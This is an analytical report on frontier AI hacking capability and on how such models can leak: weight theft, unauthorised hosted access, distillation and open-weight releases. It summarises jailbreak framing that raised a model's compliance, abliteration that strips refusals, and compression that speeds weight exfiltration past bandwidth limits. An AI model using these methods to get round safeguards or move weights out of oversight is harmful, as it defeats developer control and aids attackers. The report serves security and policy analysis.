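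The 16 exploits would not necessarily get an attacker into somebody's computer. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, not the whole browser. The Windows flaws were all local, so an attacker must already be running code on the machine to use them. Xiao and colleagues say that choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources. The researchers also switched off the safeguards on the publicly available models they tested, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Somebody holding the weights might, after fine-tuning the model to remove the safeguards.

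### Outside benchmarks and Epoch's doubts

Both sets of results come from a company that sells the model and benefits if people think it is powerful. Two tests that came mostly from university researchers provide a partial check. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's scores on both.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real, already fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with V8's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine's process using 21 of them. Only one other model on the scoreboard did this, with two flaws, and it needed a special harness. Anthropic tested its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

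ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. Models had two hours for each flaw, with some of the usual security protections turned off. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's creators privately told the research organisation Epoch AI that they estimate only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack, so 157 is roughly a quarter of what was possible. In both benchmarks, each flaw counts only once, which avoids the repetition in the Firefox 147 test.

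Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for and against Anthropic's claims. One reason for doubt was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos Preview on many tests, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the models appeared tied because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were too easy to distinguish the two.

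Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing, so the evidence for a jump is strongest there.

Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The software project curl was a useful test because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on its code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.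 The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was any better than the earlier tools.

If many available models can already find flaws, a thief who steals Mythos Preview mostly gains the ability to turn flaws into working exploits and to tell which ones are worth the effort. The thief may also have a stock of flaws that an older model found but couldn't exploit, like those Opus 4.6 found in Firefox. The stolen model could start with those, so in the first weeks it might produce exploits much faster than the steady rate the formula assumes.

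The lead didn't stay with one company for long. In a later update, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend.

There is less evidence about attacks on well-defended networks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded from its tests that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security, and left testing on networks with active monitoring and defenders for later work. A benchmark gives a model a flaw and an isolated machine, but someone may be watching a real target, and an attacker who crashes a server ten times while trying to break in is likely to be noticed.

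### Having an exploit and getting it to work somewhere else

The calculation treats an exploit as either usable or not, but many exploits work on only some of the systems that have the flaw. An attack on a web server, for example, may depend on the exact software version and what is running in front of it. A leaked exploit may fail on nearly every target until an expert adapts it.

Researchers got a chance to measure this in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP. The survey firm W3Techs finds PHP on about 69% of the websites whose server language it can identify. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test by Hacktron, a security company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit, built for one server setup, and asked them to adapt it to another, a realistic copy of a wiki site. Each model could reach its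 target only through ordinary web requests, as an outside attacker would.

| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Broke in | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke in | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Worked on a local copy only | over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed | over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed | nearly 19 h | $120 |

Both frontier models, the most advanced available, succeeded within hours, but none of the three that Hacktron classes as open models did. Kimi and DeepSeek never completed the first step of the attack. GLM, which had scored close to the leaders on Z.ai's benchmarks, got an exploit running on its own machine but couldn't make it work on the target.

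Exploit researcher Sean Heelan had already argued, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), that models are well suited to problems they can solve offline, where they can try huge numbers of approaches and use the one that works. He treats problems that a model has to solve while interacting with the real target as a separate case. GLM's result fits this distinction, because adapting PHP2Shell is partly the second kind of problem. The attacker can't see inside the server and has to infer its state from its responses.

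An informal second trial supports the same conclusion. Someone had put a Bitcoin key on a server with the PHP2Shell flaws and challenged people to take it. Hacktron asked Mythos to adapt its existing exploits to this unusual setup, and within two hours the model had one working on a near-identical local copy. The attempt on the live server never succeeded because so many other contestants were attacking it that its processes kept crashing, though one of them eventually got in.

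Hacktron's result rests on one controlled target and one run per model, so it could easily change with more attempts. DeepSeek's run cost about $4, and an attacker could have repeated it 24 times for the price of the successful Mythos run. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so Kimi's failure may partly reflect that choice. Kimi's run cost more than Mythos's, so spending alone doesn't explain the gap in results.

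Hacktron suggests that the gap between frontier and open models may help explain why no wave of mass break-ins followed in the days after the flaws became public. It calls this a hypothesis and offers others, such as the difficulty of making money from stolen data. Some attackers did adapt the exploit, since Hacktron later reported a campaign that had used PHP2Shell to take over 24 corporate firewalls.

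If the hypothesis is right, a leaked fixed arsenal and a leaked model are more dangerous together than apart. Exploits that fail on most systems, whether leaked or already circulating, become more valuable to someone whose model can adapt them, and that person doesn't need to find any new flaws. Adapting them still takes work for each target, so it suits an attacker with a few valuable targets better than one who wants to infect everybody. Building a new exploit from nothing can take far more work. In a separate comparison, Hacktron had models write an exploit for the Chrome browser and got one complete chain, from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, after the model had processed about 2.1 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

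The advantage of holding a frontier model may not last. In an earlier Hacktron test with a different exploit, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 completed the whole chain, while the best open models got partway. The tester guessed that the open models were about four months behind. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

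The formula can also be applied to a short lead. Suppose a thief who couldn't make any exploits steals a system that makes four a month, and a freely available model matches it four months later. By then the theft has provided about 12 usable exploits. The thief could have made any later ones with the free model, so the theft's contribution shrinks from that point just as a fixed arsenal does. A year after the theft, it's down to about three exploits, almost the same as what remains of the 20 leaked ones. The thief has about 21 usable exploits by then, but so does anyone else who has been running the free model at the same rate for long enough.

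## How the capability can get out: stolen weights, borrowed access and rival models

Someone who wants an exploit-generating system can steal an existing model's weights or use the developer's hosted copy without permission. They can also train their own model on the better model's answers (distillation), or wait for a rival company to build and publish an equally good system. The developer's chance of undoing the loss is very different in each case.

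### Stealing the weights

Much of the later work on preventing weight theft starts from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to Irregular's summary of the same title, the researchers found 38 distinct ways to attack, estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and defined five security levels for AI companies. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Several of the attacks involve little or no hacking. Nevo's list in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, compromising a supplier and an armed break-in.

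*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest of RAND's security levels. They are meant to stop theft by a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The most valuable models stay on a network with no outside connection. Their weights are kept there in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, where computers run only software that the company has tested and signed. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave, even if every other protection fails. Two people must approve critical operations.

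The draft is meant to enable AI companies to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings and chips because those take years to plan. Some of the requirements may be beyond a private company. The draft leaves open whether a company can vet its own staff well enough without government help, and today's AI chips lack some of the protections it calls for. It covers training and internal use, but a company that sells access to a hacking model would still have to connect at least one copy to its customers.

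Nevo doubts that market forces will produce this level of security, although AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. One plausible reason is that a company pays the full cost of better security, while much of the harm from a stolen hacking model would fall on others.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights as of December 2025. The best-known breach since then, at Anthropic in April 2026, let outsiders use a model, and no evidence has emerged that they copied it. This is weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice. Williams, the defence contractor's manager, took exploit components for three years.

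A developer can't recall stolen weights, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding an identifying mark in them. The developer could then recognise a copy, which might help to identify the thief.

### When a model's size protects it

The first Shadow Brokers release was about 300 MB. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB, more than 3,000 times as much. At 100 megabits per second, the Shadow Brokers files take about 24 seconds to transfer and the model takes about 22 hours.

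But 22 hours isn't very long, and a data centre's connection can be much faster. At 10 gigabits per second, the same model takes about 13 minutes. Size only becomes a serious obstacle if the developer limits how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in.

A limit also gives the developer time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, so a theft that takes D days stays undetected with probability

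(1−p)^D

Suppose a company lets 10 GB a day out of the part of its network that holds the weights, and has a 2% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. Stealing 1 TB of weights would take 100 days, and the thief would have about a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. A fixed arsenal of 300 MB would use up only 3% of one day's allowance, so the same limit would do almost nothing to protect it.

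This protection is weaker if the thief can shrink the file. Brown and colleagues estimate that weights could be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief does some retraining afterwards, though they tested this on models far smaller than today's leading ones. With 16-fold compression, the theft in the example would take about six days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise to 88%.

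The limit also has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress those answers and set a tighter limit. The most capable model might even send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a model's output is mostly predictable, which makes unusual traffic easier to spot. But a popular model handles a huge number of requests a day, and a thief can hide more data in a larger volume of legitimate traffic.

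None of this helps against an insider who walks out with a storage drive, since a terabyte fits in a pocket.

### Copies held by governments

Governments want these models too, and how they run them affects how many places the weights could be stolen from. An agency that sends its requests to the developer's servers doesn't need a copy of the weights. But an intelligence agency may not want a private company to see which systems it is searching for flaws, and its classified networks may have no link to the company. To use the model on those networks, the agency needs its own copy, which a thief could try to reach through the agency's building, staff or suppliers.

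The risk of a leak grows with the number of sites that hold a copy. If each site had an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, ten sites would have a 9.6% chance of losing at least one. Governments and their contractors also have a poor record of protecting fixed arsenals, as the Shadow Brokers leak and the Williams case show.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that run finished models and are designed to withstand the most advanced state attackers. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. RAND believes governments could build them now with proven technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. An agency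 that wants to look for flaws in the newest version of a program might be tempted to relax those restrictions.

### Using a hosted model without permission

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how the group guessed the model's online location from the naming patterns of Anthropic's earlier models. The group had learned those patterns from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The hackers who broke into Mercor had exploited a compromised open-source tool called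 LiteLLM.

Anthropic's restrictions on the model therefore depended on the security of companies it didn't run. The Mercor hackers allegedly took about 4 TB, enough for four copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, so large thefts happen where nobody stops the data from leaving.

The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware explains this as a way to avoid the attention of Anthropic, which could shut down their access if it identified them. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. Neither article reports that Anthropic had cut the group off by then. But the weights remained on computers Anthropic controlled, so it could end the unauthorised use without finding or deleting any files.

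Cutting off access doesn't undo what people have already done with it. If the group had spent a month asking for exploits, Anthropic could have stopped supplying them, but the group would have kept a small, fixed set of finished exploits.

Criminals also buy access to hosted models. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, describes underground sellers offering accounts for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. The company can still easily block each account it finds, but it has to keep finding new ones, and a buyer may lose very little time when one closes.

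The same report describes criminals and state-linked groups who break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victim's expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said one case involved Chinese cyber spies who had previously attacked the United States. This weakens the argument that stolen weights are of little use without expensive hardware, because the thief may be able to hijack the hardware too.

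### Training a model on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model is contentious.

Complaints about Chinese companies go back at least to 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service that year. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made their own accusations in early 2026. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling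 distillation the "core" of those companies' AI strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

China has rejected the accusations. The American companies and the US government both have an interest in presenting their rivals' progress as theft, but the agencies' claim is specific, and several companies had already made similar complaints. It's harder to tell how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies put the extracted data at billions of tokens. Brown and colleagues say Alibaba's Qwen2 was trained on about 7 trillion. A few billion well-chosen tokens can still improve a model a lot, but only if the company has already trained one that can learn from them.

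A distilled model is usually worse than the original. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports on the April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing the technology. Kratsios acknowledged that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the American models, but wrote that they sell for less and their makers can leave out the safeguards.

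Distillation may be least effective at copying hacking ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains the gap. This is plausibly because AI companies try to block dangerous hacking requests, so the answers a rival can collect contain few examples of the work it would most want its model to learn.

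A developer that notices distillation can close the accounts to stop further collection through them, but it can't remove what the rival's model has already learned. Collection may also continue without those accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

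### Rivals who publish

A rival can also catch up through its own research, helped by ideas that spread between companies. In a follow-up to its report on weights, RAND examined how to protect these ideas and concluded that they are much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of people who may change jobs.

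If the rival publishes its weights, nobody can undo the release. A similar capability may then be available to everyone, even if the original developer did everything right.

ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier of openly available AI to China instead of reducing attacks. American companies give only a few hundred approved organisations access to their most capable hacking models, while Chinese companies lead in open-weight releases. The restrictions can't fully explain China's lead, since Chinese companies were publishing strong models before Mythos Preview existed.

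### How far behind the open models are

If a freely available model will soon match a closely guarded one, stealing the guarded model gives a thief only a temporary lead. Several organisations have tried to measure how long that lead lasts in hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a lag of four months. The models also had to break into simulated networks step by step. On one network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. In AISI's tests of open-weight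 models from most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion about the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several hacking benchmarks into one score that accounts for task difficulty. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, which again puts it about four months behind.

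By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. *Open-weight models* lists it as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matching the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had found that open models lagged by an average of only four months in general ability, so they may be further behind in hacking than in other things.

Two more tests compared success rates without estimating a lag. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had not produced a full exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. In November, the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on WIRED's coverage, states that OpenAI's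 restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved 81% of objectives and a DeepSeek open-weight model achieved 73%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

| Test | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind |
| AISI, simulated network | July | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months behind |
| CAISI, combined score | July | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months behind |
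| UK AISI and CAISI, exploit writing | July | Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 full exploits, against an average of 20 |
| Epoch AI, combined index | October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months behind |
| Vals, two simulated networks | November | DeepSeek | 73% of objectives, against 81% |

### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because the tests differ in difficulty. Vals' second scenario required the model to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. The OpenAI model completed 27 of the 31 objectives there (87%), and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%). If the overall scores are plain averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek must have done slightly better in the easier one, about 78% to 75%. An attacker who only wants to get into a weakly defended network would gain little from stealing the better model.

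An easy test can also hide a difference between two models because both score well. Exploit writing is harder, so models are less likely to reach the top score. CAISI's combined score put GLM-5.2 only four months behind, but on ExploitBench alone it scored 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so even that comparison understates how rarely the open models produced something an attacker could use. By late October, however, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases.

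The software around the model, called the harness, also matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment in which the security company A Security put seven models in the same harness of four attacking agents and gave each the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the company had planted in its test websites, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, the same as the best closed model, and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The harness had already narrowed down where to look, and the test didn't include any of Anthropic's models. The results show that a cheap model in a good harness can do very well at a limited job like finding planted website flaws, but they are weak evidence of which model would do best against a hardened browser.

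"Four months behind" means that the open model matches a closed model from four months earlier, not that an open model will match today's best closed model in four months. AISI warned that its result might not carry over to the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The closed models have since improved again. In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberate way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer Astra model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. The tests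 did not include an open-weight model, so they don't measure how long one would need to catch up.

### What a thief gains by not waiting

The formula from the previous section can turn these lags into a rough value for a theft. Suppose the stolen system produces g exploits a month and a free model matches it L months later. The theft has then added g·L exploits that the thief couldn't otherwise have made, and if each lasts T months on average, that comes to

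g·L·T

exploit-months. A leaked arsenal of A exploits provides A·T, so the two are equal when L = A/g. With the same invented inputs as before, 20 leaked exploits and a system that makes four a month, the break-even lead is five months. T cancels out, so installing fixes faster reduces both totals without changing which is larger, as long as it shortens the life of both kinds of exploit equally.

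The measured lags range from four to seven months, and that break-even point falls within the range. The stolen system would be worth 80% of the leaked arsenal at four months and 140% at seven. The inputs are too uncertain for that difference to mean much, but the comparison suggests that stealing a model shortly before everyone gets one like it is about as bad as leaking a decent collection of finished exploits, with the damage spread over a longer period.

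In practice, L could be shorter than the published lag, because the lead starts only when the thief has the model running. That may be months after the developer finished it, and the thief needs time to set up the computers and the harness. L could be longer if the thief takes a model before its release. A spy who stays inside the company could also steal each new model as it appears, and the lead would then last until somebody found the spy.

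The lags in hacking ability suggest that stealing a single model would put the thief ahead by months. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage, which may be true of a whole research programme. A lead of months would matter most against well-defended targets, where the open models have been weakest. A state whose own companies are close to the frontier would gain least, although it is also among those best able to carry out the theft. Criminals without their own model might gain more, but they would have much more trouble getting past the developer's defences.

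The waiting time also depends on companies continuing to publish open-weight models, and the tests all used Chinese ones. If China's proposed export ban covers such models, or if other Chinese companies follow Moonshot in removing hacking data from training, a thief could stay ahead of the free alternatives for longer, which would make stealing the weights more worthwhile.

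## What someone can do with a copied model

A thief whose stolen model is four to seven months ahead of the free models has to use it within that time to benefit from the lead. The thief might struggle with refusals trained into the model, the cost of computers, a poor harness, a lack of skill or the difficulty of reaching a real target. Most public evidence on these limits comes from open-weight models, which anyone can lawfully download and change. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position, but has no community of other users to help get the model running.

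### Why refusals don't bind whoever holds the weights

AI companies train a model to refuse certain requests, and they also run separate programs on their own computers to screen requests and answers.

Training stores a model's refusals in the same file of numbers as its knowledge of code, so anyone who has the file can change the refusals. That person also decides what the model reads and how many times to repeat a request. The screening programs are separate from the file, and a thief who copied them too could leave them switched off.

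According to AISI, developers permanently lose control over model weights once they release them. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's two most advanced models under a government order shows why that control matters. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what it normally refuses) had prompted the order. CAISI researchers then tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", and the government lifted the order on 30 June, subject to conditions. A developer can't switch off, retest and relaunch a model that is running on someone else's computers.

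### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks for safety checks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's researchers published in late September after testing the model, concludes that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can, but lacks meaningful safeguards.

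The ability tests used isolated machines. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 wrote a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is small enough to be chance. The total works out to ten attempts per flaw, and repeated exploits of the same flaw each count, so the figures don't show how many different flaws each model could exploit.

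In an internal Anthropic test that uses open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero.

In other sessions, a researcher worked alongside the model. GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. This took about a day and less than an hour of human attention. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working exploit chain from two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome. That took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

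GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. When the researchers presented the request as an authorised exercise, the model engaged 64% of the time, and a second simple technique raised that to 92%. The researchers also modified the weights to weaken the model's refusals, which is known as abliteration, and the modified model engaged every time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. But nobody outside Anthropic can modify Claude's weights, so the tests don't show how Claude's trained-in refusals would hold up if someone stole them.

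A model that refuses some of the time gives very little protection when nobody is monitoring the attempts. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 99.4%. A hosted service could notice the failed attempts and close the account.

The modification cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two standard sets of harmful requests, and to 12% on a third, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The modified model did as well as the original on science tests, and some of its cyber scores fell by only a few per cent. ITmedia puts the cost at about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, or $4,400. Someone has to pay this only once per model, and several developers had published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

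"Engaging" with a request is a much lower bar than completing an attack. In tests by Riegler and colleagues, for example, an AI judge scored 40% of 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a researcher who read the answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. The same researcher found that 45.8% of the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o did produce some. Only one person made those judgements, though three automated graders also found GPT-4o far worse. The 64% to 100% range for GLM-5.3 measures how willing the model was, so the exploit tests are the better guide to what a willing model can accomplish.

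Anthropic sells closed models and loses business to free ones, so it has a reason to stress the danger, as Tom's Hardware points out. But its claims about GLM-5.3's ability have independent support. CAISI assessed the model earlier in September, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic said its own findings broadly matched.

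In its July assessment of the previous version, GLM-5.2, CAISI reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, even though it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist cleverly worded requests.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

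People may modify a model to stop it from refusing requests or to make it better at something. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions both uses of open weights. Removing refusals takes little work because the model already has the ability. Adding skill takes suitable training tasks, a way of checking the model's answers, much more computing and people who know how to train models.

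The GLM models show how much further training can add. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that the two versions share a base model and that Z.ai credits every improvement to additional training. By Z.ai's own figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in the two months between releases. On ExploitGym, the number of flaws exploited within two hours rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai describes the hacking gains as an unexpected result of training aimed mainly at coding.

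Z.ai did this with its own engineers and large-scale training systems. A criminal gang that stole the weights almost certainly couldn't repeat it, but a rival company or a state with an AI industry might be able to use them to build a better model.

OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of such training in August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking competitions, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden text. Even after this "malicious fine-tuning", gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" threshold for cyber risk. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

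The study shows that a developer can test the worst case before release, while it can still withhold the model. The results are weak evidence about today's models, because gpt-oss started from a much lower level of capability. The test may also have missed the true worst case for gpt-oss. Riegler and colleagues argue that any developer's test gives a lower bound, since outsiders with a better harness or more computing power may get more out of the same model.

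### Weights that resist modification

If developers could make refusals hard to remove, a stolen model would be less useful to the thief. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a training method that simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and teaches the model to withstand them. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack could undo such protections, and warned that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. Anyone who holds the weights can keep trying new variations, and the safeguards have to withstand all of them.

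Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, and the resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But a filtered model could still use the information when someone included it in the request.

Filtering training data may work less well for hacking than for biology. Much of the risk in biology comes from particular facts, whereas exploit writing draws heavily on general programming ability, which developers want their models to have. Z.ai's hacking gains came largely from training on coding. Riegler and colleagues cite AISI's similar suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of better reasoning, coding and autonomy. When Moonshot removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the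 model's score dropped by less than ten points and it could still do most of the test, which is consistent with this suggestion.

### If a state trained a model on its secret exploits

An intelligence agency with a private stock of exploits might want to train a model on them, because they are expert examples that no AI company has. Someone who stole that model might also get the exploits. This is conjecture, and no published experiment seems to test it with secret exploits. It is plausible because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and Anthropic's researchers noticed Mythos Preview referring to published exploit walkthroughs.

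A thief might be able to extract working exploit code from the copied model. The model might instead retain only a tendency to look in the right part of the right program, but that could be enough for a capable model to rebuild the exploit. Material that appears only once in training is generally harder to extract than material that appears many times. The agency might be unable to tell which exploits the thief could extract, and would then have to treat all of them as exposed.

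Consider a copied model that has 20 secret exploits in its memory and produces four new ones a month, with each exploit staying usable for six months on average. By the earlier formulas, the thief would have 20 exploits on the first day and about 23.5 after a year. The thief would avoid both the slow start of a new system and the gradual decay of a leaked arsenal.

Unlike the victims of an ordinary model theft, the agency would know which exploits it had used for training and could tell the software makers. It could also keep the exploits in a separate database for the model to consult, instead of training the model on them, so that stealing the weights alone wouldn't expose them.

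### How much hardware the thief needs

To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, lists the Flash model at about 321 billion parameters and 306 GiB of weights when stored at about one byte per parameter. That is 329 GB in the units used for file sizes. Storing two bytes per parameter doubles it. If larger models need the same amount per parameter, the weights alone come to:

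| Model | One byte per parameter | Two bytes per parameter | Fewest H200 cards, one byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 billion parameters (GLM-5.3-Flash) | 329 GB | 657 GB | 3 |
| 753 billion (GLM-5.3) | about 770 GB | about 1,540 GB | 6 |
| 1 trillion | about 1,020 GB | about 2,050 GB | 8 |

The H200 is an Nvidia data-centre processor with 141 GB of memory. The last column leaves little room for the model's working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is processing and the number of tasks it runs at once. vLLM's developers tested the Flash model on four H200s, and a trillion-parameter model would run more comfortably on twelve or sixteen.

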